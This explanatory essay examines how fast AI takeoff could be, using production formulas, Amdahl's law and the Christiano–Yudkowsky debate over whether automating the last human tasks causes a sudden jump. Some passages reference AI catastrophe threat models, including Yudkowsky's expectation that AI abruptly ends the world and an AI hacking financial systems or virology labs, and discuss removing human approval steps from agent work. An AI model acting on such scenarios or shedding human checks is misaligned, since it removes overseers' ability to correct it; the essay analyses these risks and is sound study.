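# Human–machine complementarity, full automation and the speed of AI takeoff

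## What is disputed: complements, full automation and sudden change

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it and more. Some people expect a sudden acceleration towards the end of that period, when machines take over the last work that only people could do. Others expect no sudden change at that point. Both sides start from the fact that people do whatever machines cannot yet do.

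A small workshop illustrates how one fact leads to two forecasts. Suppose it makes a product in ten steps, each of which takes a person one hour. Ten people work there, so it finishes one product every hour. Engineers then build machines for the steps, one after another, and each machine does its step in a minute.

On one view, the tenth machine brings no dramatic change because most of the change has already happened. Whenever a machine takes over a step, the people who did it move to the remaining steps. By the time machines do nine steps, all ten people are working on the last one and the workshop makes ten products an hour. On the other view, the last step is a bottleneck, meaning that its limited output limits the output of the whole process. The nine machines could each handle sixty products an hour, but they stand idle most of the time because the people at the last step manage only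 ten. The tenth machine puts all of them to full use at once, and output rises to sixty.

| Steps done by machines | Products an hour if workers move to the remaining steps | Products an hour if workers cannot move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |

The sixfold rise at the end of the middle column depends on the assumption that the tenth machine takes one minute. If it took six, it would only match the ten people it replaces, and output would stay at ten. The right-hand column assumes that nobody can change steps, so the first nine machines add no output and the tenth raises it sixtyfold. The dispute is therefore less about whether bottlenecks exist than about how much better machines will be at the last steps than the people who have moved into them, and how easily people can move.

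### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when each becomes more valuable as there is more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which cost-minimizing producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. For bicycle frames and wheels σ is zero, since every bicycle needs one frame and two wheels whatever they cost. For two brands of the same steel it is very large. The important threshold here is 1, because below it, adding one input without limit raises output only to a ceiling set by the scarcer input, while at 1 or above there is no such ceiling.

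The same number, σ, can describe tasks instead of inputs. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti speak of "weak links" when σ among tasks is below 1, and their *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) bases its account of growth on that assumption. Everyday experience with computers supports it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. The same post reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 per cent. That gain is large by ordinary standards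 but very small given that cognitive labour would be free and unlimited.

People and machines can be substitutes within one step of production and, at the same time, complements across steps. In the workshop, a machine at step four replaces the person who did that step. But a half-made product is worth little until somebody does step five, so a faster step four makes the person at step five more valuable. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models this with a task made up of two sub-tasks. People and machines can replace one another within each sub-task (σ above 1), but neither sub-task can replace the other (σ below 1).

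In the model, automation is partial when machines can do one of a task's two sub-tasks and only people can do the other. It is full when machines can do both, so no human work is required, though people may still do some. Moving from partial to full automation turns people and machines from complements into substitutes across the whole task. Better machines raise the value of human work under partial automation, until human work becomes the bottleneck, but make it steadily less important under full automation.

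The automated share α, the fraction of tasks that machines can do, can therefore mislead. A workshop with α at 90 per cent is still only partially automated. Whether a process counts as fully automated also depends on where one draws its boundaries. Growiec gives Amazon, in contrast to the bookseller Borders, as an example of full automation because a book reaches the buyer without any human input. That may be true of the sale, but it is hardly true of warehousing or delivery.

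### How to measure a takeoff

Writers define the speed of takeoff in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose work Astral Codex Ten reviews in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, counts the years between AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could automate all of them.

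In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first having doubled over a complete four-year interval.

World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so it grows by just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years, as the test requires for a slow takeoff, takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. If growth ran at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in successive years and then at 100, the takeoff would be slow, because output would have multiplied by 2.4 in the four years before the final doubling. Growth of 3, 3, 10 and 30 per cent, followed by 100, would make it fast. A takeoff can therefore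 count as slow even if the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling every year within five years.

A fast takeoff may have precedents in economic history. The research group AI Impacts searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled without having previously doubled within a period up to four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and a similar break probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. Estimates of prehistoric output are guesses based on other guesses, so the two cases show little more than that such a break is conceivable.

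Christiano's test concerns the pace of the whole economy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) instead measures single advances in individual technologies. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that puts some measure far above its past trend, and expresses its size as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived ahead of schedule. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new device that raises it to 800 adds 200 units. That would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the new point clearly departs from any plausible continuation of the trend.

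AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, mostly ones that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, and found ten events that caused large and robust ones. Because of that selection, the result is roughly an upper bound on how common discontinuities are. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve fitted to past data. If ships had been growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that an accelerating curve fits the data better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020).

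The two measures do not match. If one advance doubled world output in a year, against a trend of doubling every 25 years, the discontinuity would be 24 years. AI Impacts would class that as "moderate", even though it would be the fastest year of economic growth in history.

### Four meanings of "jump"

People who argue about whether AI will cause a jump often mean different things by the word. In the workshop example, the level of output jumps from ten products an hour to sixty and stays there. Nuclear weapons caused a similar jump in the power of explosives. Grace writes that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength, and then in 1945 to about 4,500 times its strength. Whether this counts as a jump depends on the measure, since AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar.

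Sometimes the growth rate jumps. Shortly after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a ceramic was discovered in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The ceramic also raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace thinks the change in the rate was more fundamental.

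Progress could also be steep but continuous. If AI improves AI research, each advance makes the next come a little sooner. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities) notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the one before. The distinction might matter little to people living through such a rise.

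Finally, AI capability can jump without an immediate change in economic output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, cites the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in a long debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes, and its predecessor was not, but at the time neither had much effect outside the laboratory.

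Christiano's test gives different results for these four cases. If world output rose sixfold within a year and then went back to growing at 3 per cent, the takeoff would be fast. A permanent change from 3 to 20 per cent growth would not be fast, although after about twelve years the economy would be larger than in the first case. A steep continuous rise could be fast or slow, depending on how steep it was. A jump in capability would not count until somebody put the capability to use.

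### Being able to automate, and doing it

That last delay can run to years. When Davidson writes that AI "can automate" a job, he means that it is clever enough in principle; companies still have to adapt it to the work. Automating one task also leaves the rest of the job to be done. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives the example of radiology, where developers built one AI as an automation tool even though the whole of a radiologist's work can't be automated for now. Law can add a further delay. Yudkowsky expects that AI able to drive cars may not get permission to drive them before far more dangerous AI exists. He also notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that approval takes most of the remaining time.

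Slow adoption often smooths out sudden changes. If a thousand workshops install the tenth machine in different months, total output rises gradually even though each workshop's output jumps. But adoption can also turn gradual progress into sudden change. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) presents a model in which a product's quality is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Firms may then automate several tasks at once, even though the machines have been improving gradually.

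Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can have a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, slightly faster than the ocean liners of the day. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but this didn't shorten the Atlantic crossing because none could fly that far. In 1919 one could, and the record speed for the crossing roughly quadrupled. Similarly, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows steadily, total output may hardly move until AI is close to transforming everything. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's measure, which is based on economic output, even though the technology had improved slowly.

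### Warning and time to adjust

The speed of takeoff affects what people could do about it. Astral Codex Ten explains that years of exceptional but not yet overwhelming growth would make it obvious that something enormous was under way. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level and learn from the results, and governments would have time to act, even if clumsily. In a fast takeoff, the safety work would have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system might control what followed. Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk about the Jones and Tonetti model are more hopeful, arguing that if weak links delay explosive growth, humanity may have time to deal with inequality, politics and the risks of AI itself.

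The economy may not give that warning, however. Wages could be an especially poor signal. In Growiec's model they rise as long as automation is partial, so workers' pay would keep improving until the change that makes them dispensable was near. Output might be no better a signal. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its usual trend until AI abruptly ends the world, since that AI would not need to be used in the ordinary economy first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the economic gains to come late but argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward, because production needs nearly every link in the chain while a criminal needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output and still be able to hack a financial system or a virology laboratory.

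## The arguments: people fill the gaps, or the last human step holds everything back

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano considers and rejects an argument for a jump at full automation. Suppose machines do a share p of the subtasks in a large task almost instantly, and a fixed number of people do the rest. As in the workshop whose workers move to the remaining steps, output is proportional to 1/(1−p), so it is a hundred times its original level when machines do 99 per cent of the subtasks. At 100 per cent the formula gives no finite answer. Human work no longer limits output, which rises until something else does, such as the supply of computers.

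The argument rests on three assumptions: every subtask is necessary, people can move to whichever subtasks are left, and a machine either does a subtask well or cannot do it at all. Christiano disagrees with the third. He expects machines to do the whole job early but badly, with people improving the results by less and less as the machines get better. By the time people leave, they are "modestly improving output rather than acting as a sharp bottleneck", according to the summary that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021. In translation, for example, a program drafts the whole contract and a translator corrects it. Better drafts need fewer corrections, so the translation is only slightly worse when the translator leaves.

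In the same discussion, Christiano explained this by treating total output as x + y, where x comes from people and y from machines, and y grows faster. He guessed that AI's impact would take something like a year, rather than weeks, to double around the time it matched people's. The table shows what follows if people's output stays at 1 and machines' output starts at 0.1.

| Year | Output of people | Output of machines | Total | Growth in the past year |
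| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 62% |
| 6 | 1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 76% |

Machines' output overtakes people's between years 3 and 4, with no sudden jump in the total. If everybody stopped work in year 6, output would fall by 14 per cent. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, because output more than doubles in the first four years, before it has doubled within a single year. But how gradual the takeoff is depends on how quickly machines' output doubles. If it doubled every week, the table would cover six weeks.

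Christiano adds that when something else causes a jump, phasing people out makes it smaller. Suppose a breakthrough raises what machines can do unaided from 2 units to 20. If people added another 2 units before the breakthrough and nothing after it, the total rises fivefold, from 4 to 20, instead of tenfold.

The table assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes for the whole job. The formula assumes that they can replace each other only one subtask at a time, and that no amount of one subtask makes up for a lack of another. Real work contains both cases. A better draft makes up for a less careful translator, but no draft can replace a lawyer's signature if the contract needs one. Christiano's answer therefore works where machines can make a poor attempt at everything, but not where they can't do one necessary step at all. He wasn't certain of it, and in late 2021 he put the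 chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 per cent.

### People fill the gaps

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a more general argument in his discussions with Yudkowsky, also in 2021. He expected few thresholds in AI's impact, because at any point people will do whatever AI cannot. If science needs a hundred kinds of task and machines can do five, people do the other ninety-five. Later, machines do fifteen and people do eighty-five. The work speeds up overall with each handover, and there is no particular day when AI starts doing science in place of people.

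This argument is easy to confuse with Christiano's answer, but it allows for tasks that machines can't do at all. It explains why machines become valuable long before they can do everything. It does not show that handing the last tasks to machines has only a small effect, because in the 1/(1−p) formula the people who do the last five tasks out of a hundred are the ones who limit output.

AI Impacts examines several more specific reasons to expect a sudden change near human level and finds them weak. One is that machines' skills are uneven. A machine must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person, so by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, a car that can drive safely in all conditions might be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles, and cyclists' safety could jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that people can use a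 machine's better skills before it can do the whole job. Drivers already let computers find the route, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. A car can presumably also warn its driver about a cyclist years before it can drive itself.

AI Impacts adds that one kind of process often replaces another, but large discontinuities are rare, so replacement can't often cause them. This is a reasonable starting point, but the discontinuities AI Impacts has documented involve things like ships, explosives and superconductors. They are weak evidence about what happens when the last person leaves a process, because for most of history hardly any complex process was fully automated.

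Steady technical progress can also bring a sudden payoff when it crosses a threshold. For example, boats may improve a little every year until they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people who foresee a large payoff spend heavily to reach it early. If guns fired at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times as useful at just over 500, gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would not jump even though speed did.

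The same reasoning applies to the workshop. If a tenth machine would multiply output by six, the owner will pay for a clumsy and expensive one well before a cheap one exists. AI Impacts says it does not know how well supported this theory is. Software is also a harder case for the theory, because a program that is expensive to develop costs very little to copy, and the high price may not last. AI Impacts replies that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on just as many machines.

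The third of these entries concerns competition with people. A small improvement could have a large effect if it takes a machine from slightly worse than a worker to slightly better, because the machine might earn nothing before the improvement and take the job after it. AI Impacts replies that machines will overtake people gradually, because workers differ in skill and a machine's advantage varies by task. It would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important respect, since steady progress would then carry machines across it quickly.

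### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky called Christiano's point about 100 per cent automation "not very relevant" to his own view. He also thought it poorly described how horses disappeared from transport, or people from top-level Go, since nobody kept a horse harnessed to a car for a modest gain in speed.

The horse example supports both men, depending on what one counts. The change was abrupt within a single vehicle, but a city's total transport was the sum of journeys by horse and by car, as in Christiano's table, and one could shrink while the other grew. Go is different because a game has only one player on each side, and the second-best player's moves add nothing to the best player's. So it matters whether the work that drives AI progress is more like a city's traffic, where many contributions add up, or more like a single game.

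He objects more broadly that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. No earlier company had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and now has a tenth of its value. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a comparison of this kind of threshold to a machine that starts to work when somebody adds the last gear. People filling the gaps wouldn't help such a machine, because turning one gear by hand doesn't make the rest run at full speed.

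Another reason Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until AI crosses a threshold is that he thinks law and bureaucracy limit growth more than technology does. He argues that open borders and more housebuilding could raise output enormously but are illegal, and that AI that builds houses will be illegal too. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place because they are not language barriers. On this view, people do fill the gaps, but many of them are gatekeepers, and growth jumps when an AI can act without their permission.

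Christiano agreed with part of this. If people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later become willing, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely. If he is right, a smooth takeoff depends on people using each improvement as it arrives, as well as on steady technical progress. People have not held back from using AI in AI research. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay that argues against fast takeoff, describes AI tools as abruptly transforming the jobs of engineers and researchers. Yudkowsky's point about permission is more plausible for medicine or housing than for work inside AI companies.

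### The last bottleneck

A jump could in principle come anywhere between the first automated task and the last, but there are four separate reasons to think jumps would cluster at the end. The reasons come from different writers, none of whom combines all four into one argument.

The simplest argument comes from Growiec's model, in which full automation removes the human bottleneck. He calls this change a "non-convexity", which here means roughly that the gain from automation can stay modest for a long time and then surge when machines take over the last human task, rather than shrinking steadily as they do more of the work.

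Economic history supports the premise that slow sectors hold back fast ones. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones discuss Baumol's cost disease in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As farming and manufacturing became far more productive, their share of the economy fell, while the share of slowly improving services rose. Essential activities that are hard to improve may therefore limit growth more than the things people already do well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machine productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Each year that a task stays with people, it falls further behind and the gain from automating it grows.

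Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in most important century full automation* he concedes that automating almost everything could be very different from automating everything, and that a small gap in what AI can do could greatly reduce its impact. He thinks a few human tasks could remain, but they would have to be quite small. His forecast therefore needs an extreme degree of automation, and he cannot assume that 95 per cent automation would bring something like 95 per cent of the effect.

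Gradualists can answer that people would work on improving the last human step long before it was automated. Coey points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there would be intense economic incentives to direct innovation at the tasks that hold everything else back. Better tools would then make the remaining people more productive, so the bottleneck would ease before it disappeared. But the same incentives might also make it disappear sooner, so the jump would be less abrupt but not necessarily later.

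Removing people may also expose the next bottleneck. Karnofsky notes that even fully automated research might have to wait for real-world experiments. In the workshop, the tenth machine could raise output from ten products an hour to sixty, but if the supplier delivers material for only twelve, output rises by only a fifth. A large jump therefore requires that people are the tightest constraint and that everything else has a lot of slack.

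Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether research would count as faster if AI sped up every part of it except the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano replied that he meant the improvement in overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. If human gatekeepers became the main bottleneck, he said, AI would never double the speed of research and his forecast would be wrong. His forecast of a gradual takeoff therefore depends on the empirical assumption that the remaining human steps won't limit output very much.

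### Speed that people cannot borrow

When the translator left, the customer lost some polish but got the contract in seconds instead of an hour. A person can use a machine's knowledge, memory or eyesight, but has trouble using its speed. AI Impacts concedes this in its entry on uneven skills. If computers are fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use their speed while still doing the steering. The speed advantage can't be used until the machine can do without the person, and then it arrives all at once.

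*Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies a similar idea to research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. People usually cite it to argue that AIs doing research would be slower than they look, because some part of the work would hold them back. The post suggests that the law could also apply to people. If human researchers would need 100 years to build superintelligence, much of that time is probably due to something people are bad at, and AI researchers without that weakness might need far less time. Teamwork with machines won't always fix the weakness. A calculator makes a person much better at arithmetic, but adding a person to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, does not improve its Go. The post itself starts from the more cautious assumption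 that the law slows people and machines about equally.

But people can be removed from the process gradually. Suppose an AI agent carries out a project in a hundred steps of one second each, and a person takes ten minutes for each approval. With an approval after every step, the project takes nearly 17 hours. With one after every tenth step it takes 102 minutes, and with a single approval at the end, 12 minutes. Without any, it takes 100 seconds. The project becomes about 600 times faster overall, but this happens in three stages, and removing the last approval makes it only seven times faster.

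This works if fewer checks are acceptable. It fails for driving, because nobody can approve every tenth turn of the wheel, and it would fail on a stock exchange where computers match orders within a fraction of a second. AI Impacts' exception is therefore real but narrow, covering work in which the person must act continuously and at the machine's pace.

The change is smoother still if the translation bureau can choose when to automate. Suppose it keeps its translator until customers value immediate delivery about as much as her polish. When it lets her go, speed jumps, but the value of the service hardly changes. Value then grows faster, because customers get the machine's further gains in speed without having to wait for her. A voluntary handover therefore changes the rate of growth more than the level. The level jumps only if the machine itself improved suddenly, or if something, such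 as a law requiring a sworn translator, kept her in place after she had stopped being worth the wait.

The polish a human researcher adds may stay valuable for some time. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts that over the coming decade researchers will work with increasingly capable agents on problems that neither could solve alone. As long as that is true, removing the researcher would save time but also lose results.

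### One system, many occupations

The argument that people fill the gaps is weaker if many gaps close at once. In the workshop, output reaches ten products an hour by the ninth machine only because displaced workers have moved to the remaining steps. Suppose instead that machines do five steps, output is two products an hour, and one general machine then takes over the other five. Output rises thirtyfold, from two to sixty, instead of sixfold, from ten to sixty, because workers had no chance to move to the last step first.

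Yudkowsky is the main source of this argument. He thinks an AI could master whole groups of fields at once, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection gave our ancestors minds suited to chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the same minds could also design nuclear power stations. Since few genes separate people from chimpanzees, a small change must have opened up many fields together. The remaining gaps in what AI can do in different occupations might likewise have a common cause. If AI could not replace accountants, engineers or lawyers because it lost track of long projects, one improvement might let it do all three jobs.

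Davidson reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in AI progress. He thinks that AI able to do all cognitive tasks may not be much harder to build than AI able to do 20 per cent of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* he gives about a 10 per cent chance that the interval between the two is less than three months, 25 per cent that it is less than a year, and 50 per cent that it is less than three years. These figures assume that AI able to do all such tasks arrives by 2100, and he says that they are not robust. If machines take over the last four-fifths of tasks within a year, firms have little time to move people to the tasks that machines cannot yet do.

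Christiano answers that evolution is a poor guide to engineering. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so their uselessness at it shows little about how hard it is to build something moderately good at science. Engineers do aim at usefulness, so he argues that if generality is valuable, they will build it in as early as they can, even if the system is slower or worse as a result, and the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but replied that such a system might combine weak general reasoning with abilities no early human had, such as quickly mastering any field with a large store of data. It might then be weaker than people in some ways and already far stronger in others.

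AI Impacts answers the idea that one simple discovery might be enough by pointing out that people have discovered many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. Christiano expects sudden progress mostly in fields where little has been spent on research. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at around 10 billion dollars a year and expected something more like trillions before AI transformed the economy. With that much effort, somebody should find each partial solution soon after it becomes possible.

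The gaps may also have less in common than Yudkowsky's argument requires. A single advance in reasoning would not give an AI a nurse's hands, a judge's legal authority or an electrician's ability to get into the cellar. The argument is strongest for work that people do entirely on a computer, which includes most AI research.

### Machines that improve machines

While people do some of the work of improving AI, every improvement has to wait for them. If machines did all of it, the output of one generation could go directly into making the next. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron releases k more on average. At k = 0.999, a single neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out, but if k rises smoothly to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing.

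A reaction that crosses the threshold will grow, but not necessarily fast. At k = 1.001, it takes 693 generations to double. That is about a fifteenth of a second if each generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, and nearly seven centuries if each lasts a year.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, as a neglected quantity in arguments about AI. AI progress can't go to infinity by a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Christiano imagined AI that doubles the speed of research, doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, they all fit into a year. But each round may involve training and testing a system, and if no round can take less than a month, the intervals shrink to a month and stay there. The speed of research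 would then double every month, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

Other sceptics doubt that the loop will run even that well. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but denies that a fast takeoff follows. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the frictions in research and deployment are structural, so they don't disappear just because companies develop models faster. AI Impacts points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. These are reasons for doubt rather than measurements, and they leave open how much of the friction comes from people, which is the part that full automation would remove.

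The feedback loop is also only loosely tied to full automation. It can sustain itself while people still contribute, if machines do a large enough share of the work, and it can die out even without people if each improvement makes the next one too hard to find. The loop requires machines to do AI research, but not other jobs such as nursing or plumbing. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work, so growth in AI capability could surge once machines take over that research, years before they take over the rest of the economy.

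### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is empirical. Christiano's answer depends on what machines can do just before people leave. If machines can already do every part of the job tolerably well, little is lost when people leave, and the work speeds up only a little. If machines can't do one necessary part until near the end, the people who do it hold back everything else, and the 1/(1−p) formula is the better guide. Records of how particular jobs were automated could show which case is more common.

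Comparisons of people, machines and mixed teams help show how long it will be worth having people fill the gaps in what machines can do. If mixed teams outperform machines alone for decades, firms have a reason to keep people and remove them slowly. If that advantage lasts only a year or two, firms could hand the work over almost as soon as machines match people. The comparisons have to measure speed as well as quality, because a team that makes slightly better decisions a thousand times more slowly may still lose to the machine.

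How smoothly the value of output changes also depends on why people remain in a process. If firms can remove them as soon as it is profitable, the value should change smoothly. But if law, liability or habit keeps people in place for years after that point, the machines' unused advantage grows, and a rule change could release it all at once.

For AI research, the numbers that matter most are the share of the work that still waits for a person, the time one round of improvement takes, and how much of that time is spent on computing and experiments. Removing people makes each round up to ten times faster if they account for nine-tenths of the time, but only about 11 per cent faster if they account for a tenth, however capable the machines are.

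## What production formulas say about the last human tasks

The last human steps in a process matter more when they make up much of the work, when the machines around them are fast, and when nobody can rearrange the work around them. Production formulas express these conditions as numbers. The simplest formulas hold technology constant and compare output before and after machines take over another share of the work, regardless of how long that takes.

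### A workflow that stays the same

Amdahl's law applies when the steps of a job and their order never change. Suppose machines m times as fast as people take over steps that used to fill a share p of the time. Those steps now take p/m of the original time and people's steps still take 1−p, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (p/m + 1 − p)

As machines get faster without limit, this approaches 1/(1−p), the formula in the argument that Christiano rejected.

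| Share of the work machines do (p) | Machines 2 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 10,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 50 | 99 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |

If machines do a share p of the work and are m times as fast as people, going to full automation multiplies speed by 1 + (m−1)(1−p). When people still do a tenth of the work, that is 1.1 for machines twice as fast as people and 10.9 for machines 100 times as fast. A small human share therefore doesn't guarantee a small speedup. If people's share falls tenfold while machines become ten times faster, the remaining speedup hardly changes.

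The steps people still do can speed up too. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the law to any number of steps, each with its own speed-up. The overall speed-up is the harmonic mean of the individual speed-ups, weighted by each step's share of the original time. If machines do nine-tenths of a job 100 times as fast and better tools double people's speed at the rest, the job runs 17 times as fast, and full automation would multiply that speed by another 5.9. If the tools make people ten times as fast, full automation would multiply the job's speed by only another 1.9, as in Christiano's gradual handover.

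*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the law to challenge *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI eventually speeds up AI research 2,000 times. At that rate, less than one hour can stay at the old pace out of every 2,000 hours of the original work, roughly a working year. The essay doubts this is possible in a field that includes cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. The forecasters had argued that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress, even if running them still took half of researchers' original time. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this kind of gain because it assumes the steps stay the same.

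Part of that dispute was about definitions. One of the forecasters explained in the comments that their "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers now do to improve AI's research abilities. The essay's author accepted that the Amdahl objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of such milestones. If p is 1 by definition, Amdahl's law sets no limit, and the remaining dispute is over how hard the milestone is to reach.

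Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, adapts the law to people who direct AI agents. A project consists of many small decisions. A person must specify the ones the agent can't predict, and check and correct its work. In simulated projects of 5,000 decisions, human effort per decision was 0.84 units with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more accurate one that caught most of its own errors. With either agent, doubling the size of the project about doubled the human effort. In the model, effort stops growing with project size only when specifying, checking, correcting and dividing up the work all take no human effort. Liang calls this sharp change the model's boldest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong, since an agent that learned during a project might need less and less guidance.

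The sharp change appears as projects get larger, and doesn't imply a sudden change over time. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step project succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and a person checks often enough to keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80 per cent. That takes a check every 22 steps, or about 45 in all. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it takes a check every 223 steps, or about four in all. The human share can therefore shrink gradually towards zero. Whether the remaining jump shrinks with it depends on how much faster the machines have become in the meantime.

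Amdahl's law also assumes that people use faster machines to finish the same job sooner, whereas Gustafson's law, which Liang cites as a counterpoint, assumes that they take on a bigger job in the same time. Suppose an analyst spends one hour framing a question and nine hours calculating. With a computer 100 times as fast, she could finish in an hour and five minutes. Or she could still work ten hours and do 900 hours' worth of calculation after the same hour of framing, which is about 90 times as much work in total. Her answer probably wouldn't be 90 times as valuable. Its value would depend on how well extra calculation makes up for a lack of extra thought, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

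### When people move to the remaining tasks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for AI research that includes both σ and the movement of people between tasks. A laboratory has L researchers and an amount X of machine labour, counted in researcher equivalents. Machines can do a share α of the tasks, and on those they are interchangeable with people. Only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1, and the laboratory divides people and machines among them so as to get the most research done. Its output is then

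[α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below a threshold α* = X/(L+X). At or above the threshold, output is simply L + X.

When σ = 0.5, the upper formula simplifies to 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L), which resembles Amdahl's law with the task shares squared. The shares are squared because people and machines can move between tasks. If machines can do nine-tenths of the tasks, people do only the remaining tenth, with ten times as many people on each task. The human term in the denominator is therefore 0.01/L, where Amdahl's law would have 0.1/L. The machine term grows as more tasks are automated, because a fixed amount of machine labour is spread more thinly.

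The table sets L at 1, so that people working alone produce 1.

| Machine labour (X) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 | Effect of the last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | × 1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 | 101 | × 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 | 10,001 | × 101 |

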